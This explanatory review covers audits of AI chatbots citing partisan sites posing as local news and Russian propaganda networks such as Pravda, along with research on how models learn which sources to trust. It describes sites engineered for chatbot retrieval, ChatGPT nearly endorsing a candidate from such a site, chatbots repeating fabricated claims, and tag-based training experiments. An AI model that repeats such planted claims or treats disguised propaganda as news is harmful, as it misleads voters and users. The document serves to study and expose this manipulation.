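The chatbots cited left-leaning sites in 36.3 percent of the answers (61) and right-leaning sites in 11.9 percent (20). These counts add up to the 81 answers that cited either kind, so it seems that no answer cited both. If half of the questions came from each side's coverage, the chatbots cited left-leaning sites in about 73 percent of the answers to questions from those sites' coverage, and right-leaning sites in about 24 percent of the answers to questions from theirs.

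NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. That is probably the main reason for the difference, since a site with more articles has more pages that can match a question. But a political lean in the chatbots could produce the same gap. To separate the two explanations, a tester would have to compare sites that publish about equally often.

How much this matters for voters depends on what they ask chatbots. In a February 2026 Pew survey, 13 percent of US adults said they got news from chatbots, but few of them will ask questions that match a partisan site's coverage as closely as NewsGuard's did.

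### NewsGuard's interest in the results

NewsGuard sells a remedy for the problem it measured. In May 2026 it announced that its $4.95-a-month browser extension would show its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The worse chatbots appear to be at judging sources, the more useful the extension seems. NewsGuard also tested a customer's chatbot. Sadeghi discloses that Microsoft licensed NewsGuard's data in 2024, including for Copilot, one of the ten chatbots in that year's audit.

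This interest can have little effect on the count of links, because an answer either links to the Alaska Navigator or doesn't. It could more easily affect the choice of sites and questions, which NewsGuard's staff made themselves. According to Novaknown, Politico did not independently repeat the test. There is no sign that NewsGuard favored Microsoft in 2026, when Copilot tied for the second-highest rate.

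NewsGuard also has political opponents. Axios reported in 2024 that James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, was investigating whether NewsGuard could serve as an agent of "censorship campaigns". NewsGuard replied that the committee had misunderstood its work for the Defense Department, which it said dealt only with hostile foreign disinformation. In 2026 it chose six sites from each side, which partly addresses the suspicion of bias. NPR's results a month later do more to address doubts about the citation rates, because NPR tested different sites with its own questions and ChatGPT cited them in about half of its answers.

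### The Kalamazoo Beacon

On September 15, 2026, someone set up 37 websites about candidates in the midterms, registering all but one within eight minutes. VisionHeight, a digital security firm, identified the group of sites. NPR reported on it on October 30, and Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes NPR's findings in detail.

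Ten of the sites pose as local news outlets, and each promotes one Democrat in a competitive House race. The Kalamazoo Beacon, for example, says it is "Reporting on Kalamazoo, southwest Michigan" and more, but all 16 stories that NPR found on it were about Sean McCann, the Democratic candidate in Michigan's 4th Congressional District.

NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in that district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put McCann first, said that he had the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the Beacon. McCann's plan may well be the most detailed, but ChatGPT based the comparison on a site that writes only about him, where his plan would look the most detailed whatever the other candidates had published. ChatGPT went beyond citing the site and came close to endorsing the candidate.

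The operator seems to have built the sites with chatbots in mind. The sites explicitly allow a long list of crawlers, the programs AI companies use to collect web pages. Many of the articles are written as questions and answers, much like an exchange with a chatbot. The code labels the Beacon's articles as "news articles", a label any operator can add. Every site also has a file called llms.txt, which lists its articles in plain text for language models to read. Alisha Ukani, a researcher at the University of Washington, told NPR that most websites have no such file. The file is good evidence that the operator wanted language models to read the articles, but whether it helped is unknown, since ChatGPT could have found them through ordinary search without using it.

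NPR wrote 37 questions and put them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on October 22 and 23. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, or 51 percent. In 17 of these it cited a site posing as a local news outlet, and in the other two it cited the network's state-level sites. One site, the Wolverine State Report, covers five city council candidates in Michigan, and ChatGPT linked to it in every answer about them. Gemini never cited the network, though it declined to answer seven questions. The sites did not appear on Google's first page of results or in AI Overview, the summary above the results.

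The sites were barely five weeks old at the time, so ChatGPT almost certainly found them through web search rather than in its training data. By contrast, some of the 2024 answers involving Dougan's newspapers could have come from training data.

NPR asked each system each question only once, and the same chatbot can give quite different answers to the same question, so the 51 percent is a rough figure. When NPR later repeated one query five times, ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time but did not always describe McCann's plan as the most detailed.

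Gemini's result may not mean that it is better at recognising fake newspapers. Only a month earlier, NewsGuard had found it citing partisan local-news sites in 10 of 24 answers. In early October, at least one of the 37 sites was on the first page of Google's results, above Ballotpedia, an established reference site on US elections. Google's spokesperson, Davis Thompson, said that the company had detected a policy violation in that instance and taken "swift action", and that its generative AI features rely on Search's ranking systems. If Google demoted the network before October 22, the Beacon may never have appeared in the search results Gemini used.

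OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said that ChatGPT's search tools "cite from a range of sources so people can explore" and judge for themselves. He also said the company acts to improve its models' responses when people point out problems. NPR ran its five repeat queries after receiving this reply, so any fix did not yet cover that question.

The appeal to users' own judgment is weak in this case, because a voter who clicks through to the Beacon is unlikely to find out who runs it. NPR couldn't find out who ran the sites, even with help from security specialists. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee denied involvement, as did JoAnna Mendoza, an Arizona candidate whom the network promotes. Mendoza said she didn't know who was responsible. McCann and three Democratic political action committees did not respond.

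Experts disagreed somewhat about how serious the deception was. Most of the sites are openly partisan in tone and link to sources such as congressional voting records. Patrick Warren of Clemson University pointed out that disguised advertising has a long history. Renée DiResta of Georgetown University did not object to campaigns writing for chatbots, but thought that posing as a news outlet was unacceptable.

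### The Ballot Brief, which did without a newspaper's name

Ian Duncan and Kevin Schaul of the Washington Post tested chatbots on election questions at about the same time. Copilot cited the Ballot Brief, the openly labelled voter guide, in 75 percent of its answers, and ChatGPT cited it in 22 percent.

Ben Torres Ezrick, who controls the site, was most recently chief marketing officer of the video service Rumble, which Werdmuller calls far-right. The mistakes the Post found seem more careless than political. The site merged two California candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile and listed the wrong committee jobs for several House members. It also credited Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office. Copilot repeated that error in an answer to the Post, so a frank description of a site evidently does not prevent its mistakes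 from being repeated.

The Post's results and NewsGuard's audit together make it hard to rank the chatbots. ChatGPT cited NewsGuard's partisan sites more often than Copilot did, but Copilot cited the Ballot Brief more than three times as often as ChatGPT. Claude's sources changed between the Post's two rounds of tests. A chatbot's performance seems to depend heavily on the site and the date, so a good result in one audit shouldn't reassure a company much.

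### The name, the ranking or the fit

NewsGuard explained its 2024 results by saying that the trustworthy-sounding names of Dougan's sites had apparently duped the chatbots. That may be right, but none of the four audits can confirm it, because a cited site with a newspaper-like name usually also ranks well enough for the chatbot to receive it and has text that fits the question.

Ranking alone could produce rates like these. Suppose that a chatbot receives ten search results, one of them from an invented newspaper, and cites five at random, ignoring names. It would cite the invented newspaper half the time, about as often as ChatGPT cited the network in NPR's test. If three of the ten results came from invented newspapers, it would cite at least one of them 92 percent of the time. To tell whether a chatbot prefers newspaper names or just takes whatever the search returns, a tester needs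 to record the results it passed over as well as the ones it cited.

The chatbots may also have cited the sites because their pages fit the questions, which is just as hard to rule out. NewsGuard took its questions from the 12 sites' coverage, and NPR asked about candidates whom the network promotes. This was a sensible way to test whether chatbots would cite the sites at all, but it meant that the sites had unusually relevant pages. The Wolverine State Report may have been nearly the only site with information about a city council race. *LLMs grooming or data voids* suggests that such gaps in reliable information may explain chatbots' references to Kremlin-linked sites.

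Some comparisons across the audits suggest that a newspaper's name was not the main reason chatbots cited these sites. They cited the Ballot Brief very often, although it didn't have a newspaper's name. In NewsGuard's audit, left-leaning and right-leaning sites all posed as local news, but chatbots cited the left-leaning ones three times as often. Gemini and ChatGPT also responded differently to the Kalamazoo Beacon, although its name was the same for both. A newspaper's name is therefore neither necessary for frequent citation nor enough to guarantee it, but it could still help a site that already ranks well.

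The best hint that posing as a news outlet does help is a detail in NPR's report. Each of the ten House candidates has a second site, which publishes opinion articles urging people to vote for that candidate. Of the 19 answers that cited the network, 17 cited a supposed local news outlet and two cited a state-level site. So if the opinion sites are among the network's 37, ChatGPT apparently never relied on one of them alone, although they promoted the same people. The news disguise may be the reason. But ChatGPT could also have preferred the supposed news sites because an article that sets out a candidate's plan answers a question about affordability better than one that tells people how to vote.

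## Audits on Russian false claims, and the dispute over their cause

Ten chatbots repeated false claims from a Russian network of news sites in about a third of their answers, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). Seven weeks later, Maxim Alyukov and three other academics asked four chatbots some of the same questions. In *LLMs grooming or data voids*, they report that only 5 percent of the answers supported a false claim.

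The two groups also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard blames LLM grooming, which is bulk publishing aimed at models, while the academics blame data voids, which are topics with few good sources.

### The Pravda network

The sites belong to the Pravda network, also called Portal Kombat, which started in April 2022. The French agency VIGINUM exposed it in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. *Pravda* means "truth" and was the name of the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. The similarly named Pravda.ru is a separate business.

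The network doesn't produce its own reporting. Walter and Muros (2025), in *How do I spot errors in AI chatbots?*, list its main sources as pro-Russian social media accounts, Russian news agencies and the websites of local institutions. The articles tend to have awkward wording and mistakes in converting Cyrillic names to the Latin alphabet. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes about 20,000 articles every 48 hours, or 3.6 million a year. NewsGuard has identified 207 false claims in them.

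Its pages look like news mainly because of their names and format. About 40 sites have names that could belong to local papers, such as News-Kiev.ru and Kherson-News.ru. Others put a country or subject in front of a shared domain, as in Denmark.news-pravda.com and NATO.news-pravda.com. A chatbot that searches the web therefore receives a headline, an address containing the word "news" and text that may have come from a news agency.

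VIGINUM counted 193 sites in late 2023, and NewsGuard counted 150 domains in early 2025. DFRLab's *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025) describes how the operators were by then moving the sites under news-pravda.com, with 140 subdomains aimed at more than 83 countries and regions. Subdomains need no registration, so 140 "outlets" may have taken very little work. A chatbot company can block all of these subdomains by blocking news-pravda.com, but NewsGuard warns that the network keeps adding new domains, which such a block would miss.

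Other websites have given the network some credibility by linking to it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found such links in Wikipedia's citations and in Community Notes, the corrections that users attach to posts on X. A chatbot could then find a Pravda article through a page that people generally trust.

### The argument for grooming

The network had a tiny audience. Its 67 Telegram channels had 43 followers on average, and its X accounts had 23. According to NewsGuard, its English site had about 955 visitors a month, while RT, the Russian state broadcaster, had 14.4 million. The American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, concluded that so much output for so few readers was probably meant for language models, and it called the tactic "LLM grooming".

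This inference is reasonable, but other explanations are possible. Automated copying costs little, and a contractor can show a client an impressive number of articles whether or not anyone reads them. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, who told a Moscow conference in January 2025 that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by pushing Russian narratives. But Dougan was speaking to Russian officials whom he had reason to impress.

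The evidence that chatbots were using the material came from NewsGuard's audit. Its analysts took 15 false claims that the network had spread and asked chatbots about each one, using the same three types of prompt as in 2024. Of the 450 answers, 151 repeated a false claim, 217 debunked it and 82 did neither. Fifty-six answers linked directly to a false story on a Pravda site.

Six of the ten chatbots said that President Zelensky had banned Donald Trump's app Truth Social, which had never been available in Ukraine. Four said that fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, a scene that Storm-1516 had staged on video. One of the four cited a Pravda article dated February 20, 2025.

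NewsGuard published the audit on March 6, two weeks after the article appeared, which is too soon for a developer to have trained a model on the article and released it. That chatbot therefore almost certainly found the article through web search. NewsGuard describes grooming partly as saturating the training data, but its clearest examples involve retrieval and do not show that the network has changed what any model learned in training.

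### The argument for data voids

Alyukov and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 on April 22, 2025. They used 13 English prompts. Five came from NewsGuard's audit, three concerned broad claims that reputable outlets had widely debunked, and five closely matched very specific Pravda stories, some about supposed biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They entered every prompt in each chatbot four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers.

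Only 21 answers supported a false claim, and 34 linked to a Pravda site. All 34 were responses to the narrow prompts, 14 to NewsGuard's and 20 to those that matched Pravda stories. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims linked to the network. The researchers concluded that chatbots cite it when they can't find better sources.

Their figures are only partly reassuring. Of the 34 answers with Pravda links, four used the links to support the false claim. Of the other 30, only one explicitly identified a Pravda website as a source of disinformation. About two-thirds of the 30 said that the claim was unverified or connected it to a disinformation campaign. The remaining third presented Pravda as one side in "conflicting reports", which treats a propaganda site as an ordinary news outlet even when the chatbot doesn't accept its story.

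### Why one audit found 33 percent and the other 5

The two audits differ much less on how often chatbots linked to the network than on how often they repeated its claims.

| | NewsGuard, March 2025 | Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Questions | 15 claims, each asked neutrally, with a leading question and as a malign actor | 5 prompts from NewsGuard, 5 matching narrow Pravda stories, 3 on widely debunked claims |
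| What counts as repeating a claim | Stating it as fact, or with only a caution | Confirming it |
| Answers repeating a claim | 33.6% | 5.0% |
| Answers linking to the network | 12.4% | 8.2% |

The malign-actor prompts explain a large part of the gap. NewsGuard told Walter and Muros that neutral or leading prompts drew false answers in about 16 percent of cases, but it isn't clear whether this means 16 percent of the 300 answers to those prompts or of all 450 answers. On the first reading, the chatbots gave false answers to about 16 percent of the neutral and leading prompts and about 69 percent of the malign ones. On the second, the rates are about 24 percent and 53 percent. Either way, the malign prompts produced more than half of the false answers.

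NewsGuard defends these prompts in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* by saying that propagandists do use chatbots to write false stories. That is a good reason to test such requests, but the result needed its own figure, as it did in the 2024 audit.

Scoring explains some of the rest. Alyukov and colleagues complain that NewsGuard mixed up answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation. NewsGuard's published rules don't quite do this. They count an answer as a debunk if it classifies the claim as misinformation, but as a failure if it repeats the claim and merely urges caution. People can reasonably disagree about whether answers that urge caution should count as failures.

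In July 2026, testers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally. Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, which had never published it; the source was a video imitating the magazine. Its caveat that it could find no official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) did not count such answers as debunks. This seems right, because a reader who stops after the first few lines sees only a false claim attributed to a respected magazine.

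The results also depend on which chatbots were tested. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 supporting answers in the academics' test, so leaving it out would have more than halved their overall rate. NewsGuard tested six chatbots that the academics didn't, but it published no separate scores for each chatbot, so we can't check whether those six raised its average.

Finally, the web may have changed between the two tests. NewsGuard says that attempts to repeat its audits weeks later will find new fact-checks, and that it tests claims in the month they are spreading. The second point fits its regular audits better than this one, which included claims from as far back as 2022. But some of the claims were recent, and NewsGuard's own report had become one of the fact-checks a chatbot could find. When a writer for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) tried the Truth Social and effigy prompts months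 later, ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false and linked to fact-checkers. The test was informal, and better models could also explain the result.

### What the pattern of citations can and can't settle

Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would make chatbots cite Pravda on many kinds of questions, including well-covered ones. This is a weak test of grooming through search, because a search engine ranks Pravda's pages against everything else on the subject. Even a well-planned attempt to plant pages would mostly succeed where there was little competition, so both explanations predict that the citations will cluster on narrow questions.

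Counting links to Pravda sites is also a weak test of grooming through training, because a model can repeat what it absorbed without linking to anything. At least 17 of the 21 answers that supported false claims had no Pravda link. Most of the 21 came from Gemini, while nearly all the links came from Copilot. The finding about narrow questions therefore explains the links better than the false answers, which could have come from other websites, from training or from the wording of the questions.

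NewsGuard's McKenzie Sadeghi argues that propagandists deliberately exploit data voids. *AI and Data Voids* (Sadeghi, 2025) gives the example of Jepp Hansen, supposedly a Danish F-16 instructor killed in a Russian strike on the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih in January 2025. Denmark's military said it had no such instructor. Online searches for the name had previously found little besides an obscure nineteenth-century Danish American immigrant. Several chatbots, including Meta's, repeated the story as fact.

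Inventing a person creates a data void, since no reliable outlet has written about someone who doesn't exist. So when a chatbot repeats a false claim because of a data void, someone may have created that void deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues accept that voids can be artificial, but point out that Pravda copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. A network looking for voids would concentrate on obscure stories.

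These positions are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Russian state media and Storm-1516 can invent a detail that nobody else has written about, and Pravda can spread it simply because it copies everything. The inventors then create the void deliberately, although Pravda fills it without targeting any particular question.

Later evidence suggests that both the supply of bad sources and the shortage of good ones contribute to false answers. NPR describes a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich, which finds that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Pravda adds to the supply of questionable sources, even if it has no control over the number of reliable ones. In NPR's own test, Claude's failed answers linked to state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. This is consistent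 with bad sources misleading the chatbot, but a shortage of good sources on some questions could explain both the links and the failures.

Blocking the Pravda network would not remove its claims. Sadeghi reports that by May 2025 some chatbots had stopped citing Pravda domains but still repeated Russian falsehoods, citing other propaganda sites instead. Pravda only republishes, so each of its stories has at least one other source.

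### Fewer refusals and more false answers

NewsGuard also regularly audits chatbots on false claims in the news, only some of them Russian. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots failed to answer 31 percent of prompts in August 2024 but answered every prompt in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of answers with false claims rose from 18 to 35 percent. NewsGuard attributes both changes to the spread of web search, which let chatbots answer questions about recent events but exposed them to unreliable pages.

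The headline is accurate but omits that debunks also rose, from 51 to 65 percent. The last column below excludes prompts that got no real answer, and the error rate among the rest rose from 26 to 35 percent. The figures for the summer of 2025 come from NewsGuard (2025) and NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

| Audit | False claim | No real answer | Debunk | False claims among real answers |
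|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 26% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% | 32% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% | 21% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 35% |

The chatbots can hardly have worsened as much between July and August 2025 as the figures suggest. NewsGuard picks new claims for each audit, often only about ten, so a few difficult ones can change the result a lot. If it had compared July 2025 with August 2024, it would have reported that false claims had barely increased. The fall in refusals is much clearer than the rise in errors.

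Web search can't be the whole explanation for the errors either. Perplexity was built around web search from the start, but according to The Decoder, an AI news site, it went from debunking every false claim in August 2024 to repeating almost half of them a year later. Claude and Gemini had the lowest error rates in August 2025, at 10 and about 17 percent, so a chatbot can answer every question without being wrong a third of the time.

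NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives the newest published rate in the series, more than 28 percent for January 2026. This is lower than in August 2025 and higher than in July 2025, and little more can be said about the trend.

### The Talarico video, before anyone had rebutted it

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video on X, probably AI-generated, falsely accused the Democratic Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. More than 850,000 people saw it in its first day, before X suspended the account. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers linked it to Storm-1516, which had made a similar accusation against Tim Walz in 2024.

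Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, NewsGuard asked chatbots whether Talarico had been accused of sexual abuse. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that Gemini and Copilot repeated the false claim. Google's AI Overview also repeated it and linked to pages that didn't mention the allegation.

The question was hard because a video had accused Talarico, so answering only "yes" would have been literally true but badly misleading. A good answer had to say that the accusation came from an anonymous video and that no reliable outlet had confirmed it. A chatbot can say this before any fact-check exists, because it only has to describe how weak the evidence is.

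The video was less than a day old, so training can't explain the failure. There is also no sign that Storm-1516 needed a fake newspaper. The Council's Jessica Brandt describes the episode as a data void and thinks the operation may have benefited from chatbots without aiming at them. For a few hours, it could expect almost no competition from reliable sources, and it chose a week when people were already voting.

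Chatbots usually handle a false claim better as time passes. NPR tested claims that had first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026 and that NewsGuard had already fact-checked, and chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them. AI Overview also debunked most, but Microsoft Bing's summaries failed more than half the time. A single overall rate hides the difference between how chatbots handle a claim on its first day and in its third month. Auditors who wait for a fact-check before testing will miss the period when a chatbot is most likely to be wrong.

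### A sanctioned outlet disguised as a human-rights group

Chatbots also cite Russian sources that do not pose as newspapers. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) describes tests by the British think tank Demos on articles from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human-rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it in 2021, and the European Union and the United States have sanctioned it.

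The outlet posed as a human-rights charity. It relied on general trust in such groups rather than imitating a particular one, so it was closer to an invented newspaper than to a cloned site.

Demos took 50 claims from ten of the group's articles and questioned five models about them in English, French and German. One claim was that Ukraine used the bodies of dead soldiers in meat products. Co-author Carl Miller gives the total as 3,000 responses on his site (Miller, in *AI Manipulation*). Of these, 16.6 percent endorsed the group's claims, repeated them uncritically or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9 percent discussed the topic without mentioning the sanctions, and about 52 percent rejected or debunked the claims.

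The middle group may matter most for judging sources. The foundation operates under one fixed name that appears on public sanctions lists, so a chatbot could have identified it with a simple lookup. That is much easier than working out who owns a new local newspaper.

The Demos researchers blame technical details in the foundation's pages that make the pages more visible to AI systems. To confirm this, someone would have to remove those details and ask the same questions again. The results are also weaker evidence about consumer products than about the underlying models. OpenAI replied that Demos had used a retired model available only to developers, and Mistral said that its ready-made assistant has checks that the raw model lacks.

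### How often ordinary questions lead to these sources

All of these audits began with a false claim and asked chatbots about it, so the rates they report apply only to people who ask about such claims. Google told NPR that the test questions were "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but independent researchers have found much the same.

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, built an automated system that samples documented propaganda and news items, writes questions from them and checks five prominent models' answers. They looked for answers that reproduced Kremlin arguments, gave the Kremlin's view without correction or cited known propaganda outlets. Such answers were substantially less common than earlier small audits had suggested, and were particularly rare for questions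 that resembled ordinary searches about Ukraine.

*Talking points*, a study by Maristany de las Casas (2025) for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, reports a higher figure. Four chatbots, tested in five languages, cited Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of their answers about the war in Ukraine. But RT is openly Russian, and a chatbot can properly cite it to report what Moscow says. The rate also depended heavily on the question. According to The Insider, it was 28.5 percent for questions about Ukrainian conscription and perceptions of NATO, and 10 percent or less for questions about war crimes or refugees. ChatGPT cited these sources nearly three times as often for manipulatively worded questions as for neutral ones.

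ChatGPT also cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reprinted, and presented it alongside verified media. A count of links to RT's own address would have missed this propaganda, so low citation rates can be underestimates as well as unrepresentative.

An audit's error rate reveals little about exposure without a figure for how often people ask about the kind of claim it tests. Suppose that one question in 10,000 concerns such a claim. At NewsGuard's rate of 33 percent, about one answer in 30,000 would repeat a falsehood, and at the academics' 5 percent, one in 200,000 would. If people asked 100 million questions a day, they would get between about 500 and 3,300 false answers. The one in 10,000 is invented, and it affects the result as much as the disputed rate does. Chatbot companies could replace it with a real number from their own records, and Alyukov and colleagues have asked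 them to publish aggregated data on how people use their products.

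## What models learn about news outlets in training

The associations a model forms with a news outlet during training may affect both which search results it relies on and what it answers from memory. Some researchers have studied these associations by asking models to rate news sites. Others have trained models on text with source labels and measured whether the labels change what the models learn.

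### Ratings from an address alone

The most direct way to test what a model has learned about a newspaper is to give it only the newspaper's web address. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) did this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and they later updated the paper with models from 2024. They asked each model to rate 7,523 news sites from 0 (very low credibility) to 1 (very high), or to answer −1 if it had no information about the site. They compared the answers with a list that merges six sets of expert ratings, including those of NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check.

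All nine models rated 3,077 of the sites. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with the experts', where 1 would mean that both ranked the sites in the same order and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. GPT-3.5, an older model, also scored 0.50, so the 2024 models were no better at this task. The models agreed with each other much more closely, with a correlation of 0.79. Yang and Menczer suspect that models summarise descriptions of each site in their training text, and that companies train them on much the same text. If so, agreement among several chatbots about an outlet is only slightly better evidence than one chatbot's opinion.

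Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the simpler task of labelling English-language news sites reliable or unreliable from the text of their homepages. They selected 7,715 domains and kept the 2,286 whose homepages they could download and all six models could classify. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97 percent of the sites it rated unreliable. They did worse on the sites it rated reliable, of which GPT-4o mini labelled 32 percent unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35 percent.

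In this test, models could draw on both memory and the page's text, so Loru and colleagues also ran it with only the address. They report F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both false alarms and misses. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini from 0.79 to 0.77, so the models could do most of the task without seeing the page. However, calling every site reliable would already score about 0.68 by the usual formula, which makes these results less impressive.

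If a model's rating of an outlet depends so little on the page, a model that mistakes a cloned site for the real newspaper could apply the newspaper's stored rating to whatever the clone publishes. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026), which covers eight outlets, reports that models that also process images store similar expectations about news brands.

### Political skew

Yang and Menczer also examined 2,683 sites whose audiences lean towards one US party. They subtracted the expert rating from each model's rating for each site and compared the differences for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. Seven of the nine models favoured left-leaning sites, while GPT-4 and o1-mini showed no significant lean. But when the researchers told the models to identify as a Republican, all nine favoured right-leaning sites.

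Loru and colleagues found a similar pattern among sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, where the models wrongly rejected right-leaning sites more often than others. The researchers think this happens because extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in training text, so a model may confuse ordinary conservative journalism with conspiracy sites that use some of the same words.

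Both results treat expert ratings as correct, which some conservatives would dispute. *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, by Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, compares three models' ratings of 47 outlets with expert ratings and with surveys of people from different political camps. This comparison can show whose opinions the models resemble without assuming that the experts are right.

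Chatbots cited left-leaning partisan sites more often in NewsGuard's September 2026 audit. Political bias learned in training probably doesn't explain this, because some of those sites probably weren't in the models' training data.

### Outlets a model doesn't know

The right answer for an invented newspaper in Yang and Menczer's test would have been −1. Within each company's range, the larger models gave that answer more often, and all the models gave it more often for less popular sites. The smaller models rated more sites but made more mistakes. The researchers checked 200 sites by hand and found that some models confused a site with another organisation's, and some rated a site they had failed to identify.

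Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for the site of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is at aldf.org. The models matched the name but missed the ending. Makers of cloned sites rely on much the same mistake, because a lookalike domain such as Doppelganger's spiegel.ltd differs from the real address only in its ending. This is a single example, and neither organisation was impersonating the other, but it suggests that models may not remember addresses precisely enough to detect a copy.

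Neither study included outlets as obscure as a newly invented newspaper. Yang and Menczer kept only expert-rated sites that appeared in a ranking of the 5.5 million most popular websites. Loru and colleagues chose outlets with a national or international focus, which excluded most of the local papers that operators often imitate. They also asked models to answer "reliable" or "unreliable", with no option to decline.

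When the researchers asked the models which words on a homepage had decided its rating, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick often cited "local news" for reliable sites. The Alaska Navigator could easily add those words to its homepage, and they might raise its rating. But a model's explanation isn't good evidence of what caused its rating, so someone would have to add and remove the words to find out.

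Models can also look for better evidence when told to. When Loru and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash choose and rank criteria for judging a news site, it consistently put ownership transparency in its top three, while human participants often put it last. Yet the chatbots in the September 2026 audit almost never mentioned that a site they cited was partisan, so a model that ranks ownership as important in a rating exercise may still not look it up when answering a question about a candidate.

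Yang and Menczer warn that someone could publish fake reviews of news sources for models to learn from in training. A new outlet has few genuine reviews to contradict fake ones, so its operator might use them to create a reputation for it.

### Learning which source to believe

The ratings show that models store evaluations of outlets, but they don't show whether a source's reputation affects how much a model learns from its articles. To test that, researchers have to control the training text. Most experiments of this kind are a few years old and used small models.

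*Taken out of context* (2023) describes an experiment with two fictitious news sources, TechNews and BusinessNews. The researchers trained a model further on descriptions of made-up chatbots, each attributed to one of the sources. They added unattributed examples of some chatbots' behaviour, which matched one source's descriptions more often than the other's. Then they tested the model on chatbots it had only seen described. It learned to give the more reliable source's answer at every level of reliability they tried. Neither name had a reputation beforehand, so the model had learned which source to follow from the training text.

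Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) asked in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* whether a source's record also changes how a model learns from new text. They replaced the names in facts about 4,000 famous people with meaningless aliases, then trained the model in two stages.

1. The model saw questions and answers about the aliases, such as that "xyz" was a queen. It also saw short statements identifying each alias, such as "xyz Cleopatra", preceded by one of two tags. The tags were random strings of letters. Statements with one tag always fitted the answers, and statements with the other never did.
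2. The model saw statements about new aliases with both tags, this time without any questions or answers. All of these statements were correct.

The researchers then asked the model about the new aliases. It answered better when the statement had come with the reliable tag, although the other statements were just as true. The researchers call the difference "small but significant", and it held over 20 repetitions with different random strings.

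In a variation closer to impersonation, the researchers made statements with the good tag true 95 percent of the time and statements with the bad tag false 95 percent of the time. The model then absorbed false statements with the good tag more than true statements with the bad one. Someone who could put the good tag on a false statement would have benefited, at least in this artificial setting.

When the researchers asked the model directly who an alias stood for, it did better on statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this, and the reliable tag did better when they merged the two training stages. Still, the result does not support the hope that models automatically discount a source without a record.

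The effect might be larger or smaller in a commercial model. It grew with model size and became noticeable at about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. But it shrank when the model processed more examples before each adjustment, and developers of large models process very many at a time.

### Putting addresses before the training text

Other researchers added labels to make training more efficient. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and calculated how much information each model had stored. In one experiment, an eighth of the text was useful, and each fact in it appeared 100 times during training. The rest was junk about people who appeared too rarely for the model to learn anything about them. The junk reduced the model's capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20. When the researchers put a special symbol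 before every useful biography, the reduction was only a factor of two.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the symbol that marked useful text to putting "wikipedia.org" before every Wikipedia paragraph. Their summary mentions domain names as if they had tested them, but the experiment used one symbol and no real addresses. Text counted as "useful" if its facts were repeated, whether or not they were true, so a propaganda site that repeated the same claims under one address could also count as useful.

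Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, used real addresses to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on web pages. For the first 90 percent of training, they put the site's address before each page. They left it out for the last 10 percent so that the model would also work without addresses. With this method, which they call MeCo, the model needed 33 percent less data to score as well on ten standard tests as a model trained in the usual way.

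They also tried other labels. All the models in this table had the same amount of training text except the one in the second row.

| Label before each page | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| None, with 50 percent more text | 56.7 |
| Site address, such as en.wikipedia.org | 56.7 |
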